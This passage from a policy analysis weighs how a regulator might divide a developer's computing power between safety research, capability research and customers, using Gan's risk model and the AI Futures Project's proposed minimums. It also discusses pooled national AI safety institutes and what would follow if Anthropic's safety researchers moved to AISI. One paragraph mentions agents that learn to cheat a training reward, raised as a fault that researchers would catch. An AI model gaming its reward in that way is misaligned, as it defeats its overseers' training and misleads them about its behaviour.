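Here h is the risk from a model of a given capability existing for a month, and k is the risk from each further advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later hazard, so knowledge gained earlier reduces the hazard for more of the period. If H is the hazard accumulated over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed that probability is 75%, so H is about 1.39. Halving H would lower the probability to 50%.

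A regulator tries to minimize H within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late. Safety research has diminishing returns, so tripling its share of computing power from 5% to about 15% speeds up learning by only 36%.

Extra computing power for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but everyone waits longer for the finished AI. Gan finds that the better choice depends on how the research chips are used once the research period ends. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all computing power, delay would be a large loss to them, and the extra computing power should come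 from them now. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well.

This result is fragile and reverses if capability research uses more than about 64% of computing power. In that case, the computing power should come from research, regardless of what customers can use later. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%. The answer also shifts towards research if customers value each extra unit of service less than the model assumes, or if the regulator lets them give up much more.

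In most variants of the model, safety should get its computing power earlier than customers get theirs. Giving safety a steady 14.8% share, taken from customers, lowers the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Taking the same amount from customers, but mostly near the start, lowers it to 51%.

The best customer-funded plan partly contradicts the claim that safety resources should grow with capability. Safety research starts with more than a third of the developer's computing power, and its share falls to 5% by the halfway point in capability, around month 15. The developer then has about 5.7 times its original computing power, so 5% equals 29% of the starting total. By month 18 the developer's computing power has grown eightfold, and 5% equals 40% of the starting total. Safety research therefore ends with roughly as much computing power as it began with, while other uses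 have far more.

The case for spending early fails if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. A threefold gain over the period would not reverse it, but a larger one could. The AI Futures Project expects something like this, and prefers to slow down late, when AI systems can do more of the alignment work themselves.

Gan also estimates how much a regulator loses by choosing constant shares before knowing how safety research works. Across ten versions in which safety work doesn't also improve capability, the fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice. In three versions where it does, the loss reached 5.9 points. Even a good rule may leave a very high risk. The chosen rule still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after the 18 months.

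The model includes only one developer, whose rivals never react. Its risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so its results can't independently confirm that group's views. The model is more useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a rule for how developers should divide their computing power once AI could fully automate coding. They would have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

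| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Research pays too, if customers can't use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| AI Futures Project minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | Not calculated |

The minimum shares protect customers and leave almost nothing for capability research. By Gan's equations, cutting that research to 5% of computing power would delay the end of the period by about 15 months, exceeding the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power would, which reduces the delay to about 10 months.

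Enforcing a safety minimum is difficult because a developer can call almost any experiment safety research. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from their safety computing. A company that hid capability research there would pay its full cost but share the benefits with competitors. But the company might then keep its newest methods out of those experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the minimum at 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising it to 25% once the rules work. Developers could also donate the computing power to outside non-profits, so the safety share could grow without all the work happening inside the companies.

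The legal route may be too slow. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that nobody has ever used existing American law to slow a technology down, and that a new rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months before companies can challenge it in court. If the race lasts 18 months, a rule begun at the start might not take effect until the race is over. A voluntary trial, which the proposal also recommends, could begin sooner.

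### Small countries should share one body

Most countries have no frontier developer. For them, the question is whether to found an institute at all:

1. A country without a frontier developer gets little from an institute of its own.
2. A shared body could attract staff and obtain access that no small member could.
3. Its members could rely on it when they needed help.
4. Therefore these countries should fund a shared body and not their own.

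In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes international bodies partly modelled on nuclear ones, with one shared effort that would start as a pilot project and grow as results came in. The plan also includes domestic regulation, so it stops short of claiming that small countries should have no institute of their own.

The financial case for pooling funds is strong. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries support an international body to monitor AI safety. If each contributed $2 million a year, the body would have $44 million, half of AISI's regular budget. A country spending its $2 million alone could hire about ten researchers at AISI's top salary, with nothing left for computers. A developer would also find it harder to turn away a body backed by 22 governments.

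The case for a small country having its own institute is stronger now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Five researchers could download GLM-5.2 and test it in their own language, or against a copy of the software their country's hospitals use, without asking anyone's permission. An institute shared by several countries would be unlikely to put one member's hospitals first.

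Members also might not be able to rely on a shared body in an emergency. Twenty-two governments might take weeks to agree to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them or angered the United States. Even if a warning came promptly, the receiving country would need someone who could judge it and tell a minister what to do.

Some plans for international control depend on national institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee any AI development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The institutes could use audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. IFP wants countries with institutes to work together on rules for automated AI research and ways to verify agreements, and recommends at least $84 million a year for the American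 institute.

Small countries would probably do best to pool the testing of closed frontier models, which is the expensive part, and keep a few specialists at home, so they would not need to copy AISI.

### If 100 researchers changed employers

Suppose 100 safety researchers left Anthropic for AISI on the same day.

The number of people working on safety would stay the same at first. AISI's technical staff would roughly double. Anthropic would lose most of its safety staff by Glass.ai's count of 119, but a smaller share by Anthropic's own broader definition. Anthropic could afford to replace them, and doing so would raise the worldwide total by up to 100 researchers. But the replacements would have less experience, and some might come from universities or other institutes.

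AISI could afford the salaries. Paying all 100 newcomers its maximum of £145,000 would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of its regular budget. But many would be taking large pay cuts, so some would soon leave.

Computing power would be the greatest loss. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If 73% of that went to research, and safety received 6% of the research share, as Gan reports from the company's own rough estimate, safety work used about $240 million worth in three months. If the 100 researchers used a tenth of that, they were using computing at a rate of about $97 million a year, more than AISI's entire regular budget. Priority access to Britain's national computers would replace some of this, but experiments that involve training large models might have to stop.

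Researchers who moved from Anthropic to AISI would have access to more companies' models but less access to each. At Anthropic they could read the weights, change the training and see what the company's agents were doing internally. They could compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more freely at AISI than any developer's employee can, but they would see only what each company agreed to show. They would still know where to look for faults in a Claude model for a year or so, but much of that knowledge would be out of date after a few new generations.

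Researchers' authority in the two settings is harder to compare. An Anthropic researcher who finds that a training reward is teaching agents to cheat can ask a colleague to change it the same day, though a manager may refuse. At AISI, the same researcher would probably find the cheating later, in the finished model, and could not make Anthropic fix it. But AISI could warn ministers and the public even if Anthropic objected.

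Moving the 100 researchers to the European AI Office would more than triple its safety unit and give them the legal powers over developers that AISI lacks. They would still need computing power to run their tests. If Anthropic had to donate the computing power they used to have, as the AI Futures Project's proposal would allow, and let them keep their access to its systems, they would mainly lose the chance to change a model during training.
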